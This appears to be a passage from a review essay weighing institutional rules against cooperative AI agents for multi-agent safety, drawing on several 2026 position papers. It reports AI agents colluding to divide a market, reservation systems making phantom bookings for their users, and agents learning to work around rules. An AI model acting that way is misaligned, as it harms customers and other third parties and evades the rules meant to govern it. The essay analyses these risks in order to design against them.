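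When an interaction harms a third party, those at its two ends might not object. Two firms that divide a market both get what they want, while the customers who pay for it have no part in the arrangement. The formal versions of the other two arguments also leave out third parties, because they measure welfare by adding up the payoffs of the agents in the game. In the simulated market, collusion paid both firms more than competition, so two agents devoted to their joint payoff would collude readily. Prosocial agents protect customers only if their concern extends to customers, and an institution's rules must likewise cover customers to protect them.

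Even honest agents may lack the knowledge that the end-to-end argument attributes to the ends. When two agents book the same room, only the calendar receives both requests. Witchel's (2025) lecture notes, *End-to-end Arguments in System Design*, repeat the original paper's caution that the argument is a guideline and that "one must use some care to identify the end points". For double bookings, the calendar is the relevant end point, so the argument supports putting the check in that shared resource.

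A check at the end, like a rollback, comes after the error. It can fix a failed file transfer, because the sender can send the file again, but it can't undo the leak of a document. The argument therefore applies best to agents that want to avoid the harm, know enough to detect it and can repeat a failed action.

### How far the position papers disagree

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) that well-behaved agents can still produce unsafe results when they share limited resources. Huang, Truong and Jin, who all worked on that paper, also wrote *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026). The two titles are compatible, though they suggest opposing camps, because the first means that good agents are not sufficient and the second that good rules are not.

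Törnberg puts more weight on institutions, but doubts that lessons from human ones will carry over directly to AI agents, and so proposes a series of experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different rules. The same set-up could test the rival view by keeping the rules fixed and changing the agents, as Huang and colleagues did on a small scale.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) want safety both inside each agent and in shared coordination layers. They call AI "solipsistic" if its developers treat everyone else as part of a fixed environment. In their opening scenario, rival reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Many people can't get a table, even though restaurants listed as full have empty ones. Each reservation system does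 what its designers asked, but the rival systems and the restaurants adapt to it.

Adaptation is a problem for both approaches. Rules become less effective as agents learn to work around them, and an agent that has learned to cooperate with its current partners will later meet different ones. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to test agents against others that adapt, and to design institutions that can change.

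They also respond to the objection that competition will weed out uncooperative systems without any special design. They say it can if the same parties meet repeatedly, can identify each other and can punish bad behaviour before it does much damage. These conditions often fail because many dealings between AI systems are anonymous or pass through intermediaries. Agent IDs and shared records could help meet some of these conditions, but cooperation would then again depend on outside infrastructure.

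The remaining disagreement is mostly that those who favour institutions worry more about agents whose values nobody can confirm, while those who favour cooperative agents worry more about situations that no rule covers. The case for institutions is stronger where conduct is easy to observe, as with payments or the number of servers, but weaker than the case for cooperative agents where quality is hard to prove, as with the thoroughness of a code review.

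Both approaches also require people to make choices about values. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that as long as humans bear the consequences of what AI does, they should have a say in the values that agent institutions embody. For prosocial agents, someone has to decide whose welfare counts in W.
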